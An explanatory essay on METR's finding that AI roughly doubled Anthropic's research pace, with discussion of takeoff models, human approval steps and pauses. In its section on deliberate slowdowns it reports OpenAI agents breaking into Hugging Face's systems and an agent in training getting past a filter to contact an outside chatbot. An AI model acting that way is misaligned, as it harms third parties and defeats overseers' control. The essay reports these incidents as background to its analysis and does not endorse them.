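There is now good evidence on how fast one AI company progresses when researchers and AI work together, though nobody has measured how an AI company would do without its researchers. The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was probably improving them about twice as fast as before, mostly because its researchers were using AI.

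### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's AI capability was growing faster than before, and how much of any increase was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. Anthropic also gave them test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its algorithms had become, figures on staffing and computing power, and internal survey results. It refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

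The main public measure is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR compared how quickly Anthropic's models gained points on it before and after October 2025. The later pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR also based its overall judgement on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

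The estimate depends partly on models that the public hasn't seen. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer internal models.

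### Why AI gets most of the credit

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the increase in pace. Suppose Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2. AI would account for 0.8 of that increase, and other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.2. AI would therefore make the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI's share were 50 percent, the company would be about 1.3 times as fast.

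METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power grew, but it had been growing before the acceleration too. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have helped start the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast transcript about the assessment, Rodriguez reports that these causes can't explain why the acceleration has lasted so long.

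The acceleration began around the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI having caused it. The timing alone would be weak evidence, since an AI company changes many things in any given month, but Anthropic's researchers also told METR that AI had sped up their work a great deal. One described finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which ones worked. In that example, people still come up with the ideas, and Claude makes them easier to try.

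The researchers described most of the gain as assistance. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. Researchers did report "signs of life", early indications that it soon might.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that a detailed account of what was driving the speed-up would help other companies go faster too.

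That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves the public with an expert judgement instead of a result that others can reproduce. Even the people who saw the evidence disagreed about it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

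### Doubts about the doubling

METR repeated its analysis of the test scores with different statistical methods, benchmarks and selections of models. Most estimates were close to 2, but they ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored lower than they should have, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look too slow by comparison.

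Ord reached the same figure, 1.4, by different reasoning. According to Rodriguez, Ord pointed out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. For example, suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and gained 19 in the past year. If 5 of the 19 came from a one-off jump, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the earlier one.

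The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had left in. He is probably right about METR's reasons, but his reply depends on evidence that hardly anyone outside Anthropic has seen. A better answer to Ord is that Anthropic also trained larger models in earlier years, so anyone who removes a jump from the latest year should remove similar jumps from the earlier ones. That would lower the old pace and raise the ratio again. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tested METR's result on public data because he expected it to be wrong, but ended up convinced by it.

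A more serious limitation is that the AECI covers only tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Chen and colleagues found that AI agents do their best research when they have a score to improve, so a company that uses AI heavily might well improve fastest on whatever it can score. The AECI would then overstate the acceleration. It could also understate it, because progress on mathematics tests has hardly sped up, yet AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

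The choice of baseline can also make the estimate too high or too low. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration. But Anthropic's researchers were already using AI during that period, so a comparison with their pace leaves out whatever help it gave them and understates the total effect of AI.

All of this evidence is about Anthropic. Other AI companies have different models, amounts of computing power and ways of dividing the work, so their gains could be larger or smaller.

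### What Anthropic has reported about itself

Whether the figure is above or below 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. The company has promised stronger security and closer monitoring of its own AI development by the time it reaches that threshold. Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold's two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability must be growing, or Anthropic must expect it to grow, twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

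In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its progress. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

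In early November, Anthropic stated in the documents for its planned sale of shares that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing the company says it has done so. In that filing, Anthropic takes into account both the current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace. The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters for Anthropic's promises, but it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how AI research works.

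Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which Rodriguez describes as doing the work from end to end while people supervise. The index rose from under 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends on how well they can judge it.

The index alone can't account for a doubling. Suppose Claude took over 26 percent of the work that people used to do, and supervising it took no time. People could then give about 1.35 times as much attention to the remaining 74 percent. A larger gain would require AI to make people faster at that remaining work too, as the researchers told METR it did. However, Claude may lead some work that nobody would have done without it. For example, a company could run a thousand extra small experiments, which would raise Claude's share without freeing any researchers'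 time.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In October 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But METR estimates that the company as a whole has become only about twice as fast.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Staff had answered them with little effort, and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company. METR's 2025 trial had also shown that such impressions are unreliable. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions.

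A randomised trial would be better, but METR's trials have run into trouble. Developers hold back some tasks, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that more and more developers refuse to take part at all, and that time is hard to measure when one person runs several agents at once. If a developer starts three agents on three tasks and goes to a meeting, it isn't obvious how long each task took her.

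Even if the polls were accurate, there would be several reasons to expect a much smaller gain for the company. Respondents tend to think of the tasks where AI helps most. If AI makes a researcher 12 times as fast at tasks that take up 80 percent of her time and doesn't affect the other 20 percent, Amdahl's law implies that she does her whole job 3.75 times as fast.

An increase in output can also overstate the increase in value. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Productivity could plausibly rise less than code output because people write the most useful code first. When code takes less effort to write, they add programs they would once have thought not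 worth writing.

The most important reason is that human work is only one of the things an AI company needs. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of the company's pace to the gain in research labour that would produce it:

1. AI capability rises because of better algorithms and because of more computing power. If each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If algorithms used to contribute two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
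2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important and that progress is proportional to the square root of their product. Without extra experiments, doubling the pace takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of labour has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, the gain might have to be about tenfold.

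Cotra uses "a tenfold gain" to mean that each researcher works as if they had ten days for every day that passes. This differs from giving each researcher nine assistants, because a team of ten people rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

On this reasoning, a twelvefold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company could both be right. Cotra's tenfold figure agrees with the polls, but that isn't strong evidence for either, because her result depends heavily on how well labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. The table starts from a twelvefold gain in labour and applies the earlier substitution function with equal weights. It assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, that algorithms and computing power used to contribute equally, and that ideas don't get harder to find.

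| How labour and experiments combine | Algorithms improve | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 6.5 times as fast | 3.8 times as fast |
| Cotra's assumption (ρ = 0) | 3.5 times as fast | 2.2 times as fast |
| Poor substitutes (ρ = −1) | 1.8 times as fast | 1.4 times as fast |

The last row gives the same figure as Ord's reading of the test scores. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, even unlimited labour would only double the pace of algorithmic improvement, and the overall pace could reach at most 1.5 times what it was. So if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace by doing or speeding up researchers' work, a shortage of experiments can't be holding the company back as severely as in that row. AI might also have made each experiment more useful, for example by catching faults before a run begins, in which case experiments would no longer be a fixed input.

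### Nine percent and fifteen percent

A company that doubles its pace once won't necessarily keep accelerating. In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI research was to acceleration that sustains itself without extra outside inputs. They found that each additional point on the ECI made research about 9 percent more productive. Self-sustaining acceleration would require a gain of about 15 percent per point.

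If research productivity rises 9 percent with each point on the index, it doubles every 8 points. At 15 percent, it doubles every 5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart, a gain that would raise productivity 5.6-fold at the lower rate and more than 16-fold at the higher one.

METR's assessment doesn't directly replace the 9 percent figure, because that would require knowing both how much research productivity rose and how many points the models gained over the same period. Cotra's reasoning gives a rough idea of the rise in productivity. A fourfold gain in labour, at the low end of her range, takes 16 points at 9 percent a point, so a doubling of the company's pace is compatible with the July estimate. A tenfold gain takes about 27 points at 9 percent, or between 16 and 17 at 15 percent. If AI's help had grown tenfold over fewer points than that, it would meet the condition.

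The staff polls allow a cruder calculation. Staff-reported productivity doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. If the two models are less than 5 points apart, the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. If they are more than 8 points apart, it is weaker than Cunningham and colleagues estimated. But the result depends heavily on the size of the productivity gain, which needs better data than informal polls. If the true gain was 1.5-fold instead of twofold, the models would have to be less than 3 points apart for self-sustaining acceleration.

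Given other findings in the assessment, 9 percent seems more likely to be too low than too high. METR saw some evidence that growth had continued to speed up recently. It also found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms would stop progress over the next 12 months, though its view of these limits changed several times and it wasn't confident in its conclusion. But Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the year, whereas the condition holds it fixed, so even a pace that rose every month could depend partly on new chips. The November findings therefore justify repeating the July calculation with Anthropic's internal data, but they aren't yet a reason to think the answer is above 15 percent.

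### Looking for results outside the company

If AI research is going twice as fast, the speedup should eventually show up in more than test scores. In September 2026, before METR's assessment came out, the writer Ramez Naam raised this kind of objection in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* On his reading, AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat while its scores elsewhere rose.

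Naam's objection is a good reason not to treat a rising index as a measure of research ability. It matters less for METR's conclusion, because METR doesn't think most of the gain comes from AI doing research by itself. An agent that writes all the code correctly but chooses the wrong experiment will fail a research task. A researcher who chooses the experiment for it might still finish in a day what used to take her two weeks. As agents get better at coding, she gets faster, even though their score on the complete task can stay at zero. Naam was also writing about another company, and Anthropic finished training some of its internal models only in the autumn.

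In a note METR published in August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. A discovery is more convincing than a benchmark score because nobody can train a model on the answer beforehand. But discoveries differ greatly in importance, so a count can rise because people publish more minor ones. AI companies also keep many of their best algorithms secret, and those matter most for recursive self-improvement, so the public record could stay flat even if progress inside the companies doubled.

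### The missing comparison

METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, and estimated how much slower the company would now be without AI. Neither comparison involves AI working without people. Two companies could each have doubled their pace of progress, from 1 to 2, since their researchers began using AI, yet differ in what would happen if those researchers left. At one, progress would stop within weeks, while at the other, the AI would go on improving at a pace of 2.5 because it would no longer have to wait for people to check its work. The two companies' test scores, staff polls and budgets could all be the same, in which case an assessment like METR's would give the same result for both.

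Some evidence suggests that Anthropic was more like the first company in October 2026. If AI couldn't make the most important contributions to training by itself, removing the people would probably have slowed progress a great deal. But the researchers were describing an AI that works inside an organisation built around people. It may rarely have had the chance to run a large project alone, because letting it try would have meant risking a lot of computing power. Claude's 26 percent doesn't measure independence either, because people supervised that work and did the rest.

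If the pace of research is now 2, METR's 80 percent implies that taking away the AI would reduce it to about 1.2. The figure doesn't rule out that taking away the people would reduce it to zero, so it doesn't show that AI does four fifths of the research and people do one fifth. To test how much the people contribute, Anthropic could give Claude a fixed amount of computing power and several months to improve a model with no human help, and give a team of researchers with Claude the same computing power and goal.

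## Whether human involvement brings takeoff sooner or slows it

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People can make it start sooner, limit its speed after that, and make the change smoother. Suppose researchers without AI tools would build human-level AI in 2035, and that this AI would then take a year to go far beyond human level by itself. If researchers instead use each generation of AI to help build the next, they might reach human-level AI in 2030. If they also check every step after that, takeoff might last four years, which is slower but would still end in 2034 instead of 2036. If the checks stretched takeoff to eight years, it would end in 2038, and human involvement would have delayed the result.

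Writers often say "slow takeoff" when they mean a smooth one. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because an abrupt change may come only after a long wait.

### Improving the tools that improve tools

In his 1962 proposal for "augmenting human intellect", the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart wanted people to speed up their own progress by improving their tools. In the definition quoted in Nielsen's (2015) slides, this meant making people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. Hunches and the human "feel for a situation" would remain useful alongside electronic aids.

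Engelbart later distinguished three levels of activity. A programmer who writes payroll software does ordinary work. A colleague who builds a better text editor for programmers improves how that work gets done, and someone who finds better ways to design editors improves how such improvements are made. Engelbart expected the third activity to make progress exponential, with people involved at every level.

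In 1968 his team gave the first public demonstration of a computer mouse, along with working hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up.

The economist Robin Hanson used Engelbart as a test case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky about whether an AI could suddenly improve itself enough to take over the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them to build better ones until it can dominate most industries. Engelbart came closer to this than anyone else Hanson knew of and had a long head start, but his tools didn't make his team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

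Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools left the human brain unchanged. A word processor makes it easier to move paragraphs around, but it doesn't help a writer think of a good argument. If typing is only a tenth as large a part of writing as Engelbart assumed, a tool he expected to raise productivity by 20 percent raises it by only 2 percent. Even that gain may do little to help anyone invent the next tool.

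Yudkowsky used k for the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose a program that speeds up other programs makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the time it saves to look for more improvements. If k is 0.2, the later gains are 4 percent, 0.8 percent and so on. The total approaches:

20 percent / (1 − k) = 25 percent

If k is above 1, each gain is larger than the last and the process keeps accelerating. Yudkowsky thought computer tools left k well below 1.

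This explains well why better text editors didn't cause an explosion, but it is less convincing as an objection to people and AI working together today. Researchers' brains haven't changed since 1962, but a language model can now write their code, suggest explanations for a failed experiment and draft the next one. It does some of the thinking that Engelbart's tools left to people. An unchanged human brain keeps k low only if the work that remains for people is both large and essential.

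### Improvement across a whole economy

Hanson argued that Engelbart failed because his team was too small. He said most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Even with the right vision, a small group can be unable to supply them all.

Yudkowsky agreed that companies run by people are limited by their reliance on progress made elsewhere. If a company creates only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by 0.5 percent. But he thought an AI could take over more and more of the work the rest of the world now does, and so gain more of the benefit from its own improvements.

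Hanson doubted that one project could do this. In a growing economy, many things speed one another up, but the economy as a whole usually still grows exponentially. He counted only three events that had greatly and lastingly raised the growth rate: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He attributed all three mainly to better ways of sharing innovations. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI going suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, while Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

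If Hanson is right, AI progress depends on many more people than the research staff of one company. They include chip designers, competitors who publish useful methods, and customers who discover what a model can't do. Replacing the company's researchers with AI would still leave most of this work to humans.

The AI industry of 2026 matches neither picture closely. Interconnects describes two or perhaps three companies with the best models and the resources to build the next ones. That is more concentrated than the growth Hanson had in mind, but these companies are huge and depend on suppliers all over the world, unlike the small basement project that Hanson took Yudkowsky to be describing.

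### AI that helps before it can work alone

In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that takeoff would be fairly smooth. He reasoned that weaker AI would come first, because a worse version of something is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI should have almost as large an effect. AI that can only assist researchers should therefore speed up their work before any AI can replace them.

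Suppose researchers without AI assistants would need 12 years to build AI that can do research alone. They work at that pace for four years, then AI assistants double it for two years, and better assistants raise it to four times the original for one more. The researchers finish the 12 years' worth of work in seven. If the new AI works alone at ten times the original pace, progress speeds up 2.5-fold when it takes over. Without assistants, the same AI would arrive five years later and speed up progress tenfold at once, so in this example people working with AI make takeoff start sooner but less abruptly.

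Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff was whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an extremely powerful AI abruptly transformed the world.

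Yudkowsky's main objection was that an earlier system can have most of the technology without having much of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain a chain reaction, it was almost the same machine but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't just slower versions of the aeroplane that succeeded. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's "technology", but they have far less than a tenth of humanity's effect on the planet.

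Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful, whereas developers try to make every generation of AI useful. This is a fair reason to expect AI to improve more smoothly, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. Yudkowsky pointed out that the small changes separating humans from chimpanzees produced many new abilities at once, and developers could come across a similar change in AI.

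So far, the evidence from AI research favours Christiano. METR found that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled and that AI, mainly by assisting people, probably accounted for most of the increase. This large speed-up came before full automation, so any later jump at Anthropic can't start from the old pace. We can't infer from this how far the pace will rise once AI can work alone.

Economic growth may be less smooth than research progress. Yudkowsky noted that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would hardly help, because regulators and manufacturers take up the rest of the time. People outside the laboratories could therefore keep economic growth near normal while AI improves quickly inside them. Christiano predicted in 2022 that when AI was doubling the pace of AI research, similar systems would be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other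 fields, and most likely about a trillion. If METR's estimate is right, AI had nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic by October 2026, so the value it is producing in other fields at the end of the year is a rough test of the prediction. A much lower figure would suggest that steps requiring people slow the wider economy more than they slow research, and takeoff would then look more sudden from outside the laboratories.

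### When the last human step disappears

Even if people and AI speed up research gradually, removing the last person could still cause a jump. Suppose people at first do all the work in a research project. AI then takes over 80 percent of it, then 95 percent, then all of it, while the remaining human work takes as long as before. The table uses Amdahl's law to show how much faster the whole project is at each stage than it was with people alone.

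| Speed of AI at its share of the work | People do 20 percent | People do 5 percent | People do nothing | Rise when the last 5 percent goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times human speed | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 | 1.45-fold |
| 100 times human speed | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 | 6-fold |
| 1,000 times human speed | 5.0 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 51-fold |

If AI works at ten times human speed, cutting the human share of the work from 20 to 5 percent speeds up a project more than removing the last 5 percent does. At 1,000 times human speed, the same cut speeds up the project less than fourfold, while removing the last 5 percent speeds it up 51-fold. A company that had automated 95 percent of its research could therefore still be far below its final pace, and its progress up to then would be a poor guide to how much faster it would become.

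The jump happens only if the last 5 percent disappears all at once. Suppose instead that AI takes over half of the remaining human work every six months, always working at 1,000 times human speed. The pace then at most doubles every six months. After three years it is about 560 times the original, which is extremely fast growth but includes no sudden jump.

People will probably hand some of their work to AI gradually. A manager can let an AI choose small experiments, then larger ones, and finally whole research programmes. Human approval can end suddenly, because a company can drop its rule that a person must sign off on every training run.

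The timing of the removal of human work also affects how abrupt takeoff is. If a company removes the last 5 percent of human work when its AI is ten times as fast as a person, the pace rises by less than half. If it keeps that work until the AI is 1,000 times as fast, the pace first rises only from 6.9 to 19.6 times the human-only pace, then jumps 51-fold when the company removes it. A human step can thus slow takeoff for years but make it more abrupt if the company later removes the step.

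Other limits would make the jump smaller. Suppose experiments that AI can't speed up originally took 4 percent of the project's time, and people still do work that took another 5 percent. If AI does everything else at 1,000 times human speed, automating that last 5 percent raises the pace from 11 to 24 times the original, a little more than double. So the size of any final jump depends heavily on how much chips and experiments would still limit the pace once people no longer did.

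### Slowing down on purpose

People can also hold AI back deliberately. A one-time pause delays later progress without necessarily slowing it, while a required approval delays every round of improvement. The faster AI is improving, the more progress a pause of a given length prevents during that time. A two-week pause forgoes a capability gain of about 3 percent if capability doubles every year, but about 38 percent if it doubles every month.

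AI companies slowed some of their own training in 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, and delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

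OpenAI went further in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in other training and testing of its most capable models and in running them with access to tools.

A pause this broad can slow recursive self-improvement because it stops the company from using its best models to do research. Withholding a new model from the public may not slow it if the company's own researchers can still use the model to help build its successor.

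It is hard to tell how much the pauses slowed progress. METR found that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace over a year that included the company's own pause. But even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for four weeks, its average pace over that year would have been only about 8 percent lower. A short, partial pause can be hard to detect in a yearly average, so the doubling is not evidence that pauses don't slow progress.

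In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a more lasting slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what other companies did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. But evaluators can inspect a company's work without slowing it. The other two steps could reduce the pace directly, but no company can carry them out alone.

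Competition is the main reason a company might drop human approval. Suppose two companies start level, and capability doubles every six months at the one that requires approval and every four months at the one that doesn't. After two years, the first company's AI is 16 times as capable as at the start and the second's is 64 times as capable. If both require approval, both AIs become 16 times as capable and neither company falls behind. Each company might accept an approval rule if the other did, but drop it if it expected the other to cheat.

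Anthropic's own policy changed in this direction. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Pressure for output can weaken human checks even without a race to build powerful AI. At the business software company that He and colleagues examined, people reviewed a smaller share of the code when engineers began producing far more of it.

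How much a company can slow AI progress by pausing depends on how widely that progress is spread across companies, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated. If one company accounts for a fifth of the field's progress and stops for a month while the others carry on, the field loses about six days of progress. A single company would have even less effect if progress were spread more widely, as Hanson expected. If two or three companies make most of the progress, as Interconnects suggests, they could agree to slow the whole field, at least until others caught up.

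### What forecasters assume about people

METR's November report led many forecasters to expect full automation sooner. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended the trend in Anthropic's index of how much research Claude leads. On that basis, he expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year.

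This forecast assumes that the remaining human work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over. A straight line through the index's published figures for February and August 2026 reaches 100 percent in early 2028. An S-shaped curve, which often describes how a new technology spreads, passes 95 percent around March 2027 but never quite reaches 100. Two data points aren't enough to tell which is right, and the difference matters a great deal if the last 5 percent of human work limits the pace.

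The index counts work that people supervise, so it could reach 100 percent while a person still read every result and approved every training run. It therefore supports the forecast that Claude will lead all the research, but not the forecast that no step will wait for a person.

Nathan Lambert, writing in Interconnects before METR's report, accepts that self-improvement is real but doesn't expect a fast takeoff. He assumes that people will keep directing the work, that they can direct only so much of it, and that the models will become harder to improve. METR's findings count somewhat against his view, since Anthropic's pace doubled and METR saw no sign of a limit that would stop progress in the following year. But people were in charge the whole time, and the doubling is compatible with the ceiling that Amdahl's law gives, which is five times the old pace if people still do 20 percent of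 the work and ten times if they do 10 percent.

*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, another sceptical essay from before the report, separates faster improvement in AI models from faster change in society. It argues that although AI is already helping to filter data, write code and set up experiments, better models probably won't quickly remove the barriers to using them, because many of those barriers don't come from a lack of capability. A hospital may have to retrain its staff, change its contracts and satisfy a regulator before it can use a new model, however good the model is.

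The essay's scepticism could be justified even if Todd is right, because he assumes only that Anthropic can do its research without people. The scepticism depends on people everywhere else, and an AI company can't take them out of the loop by automating its own laboratory.
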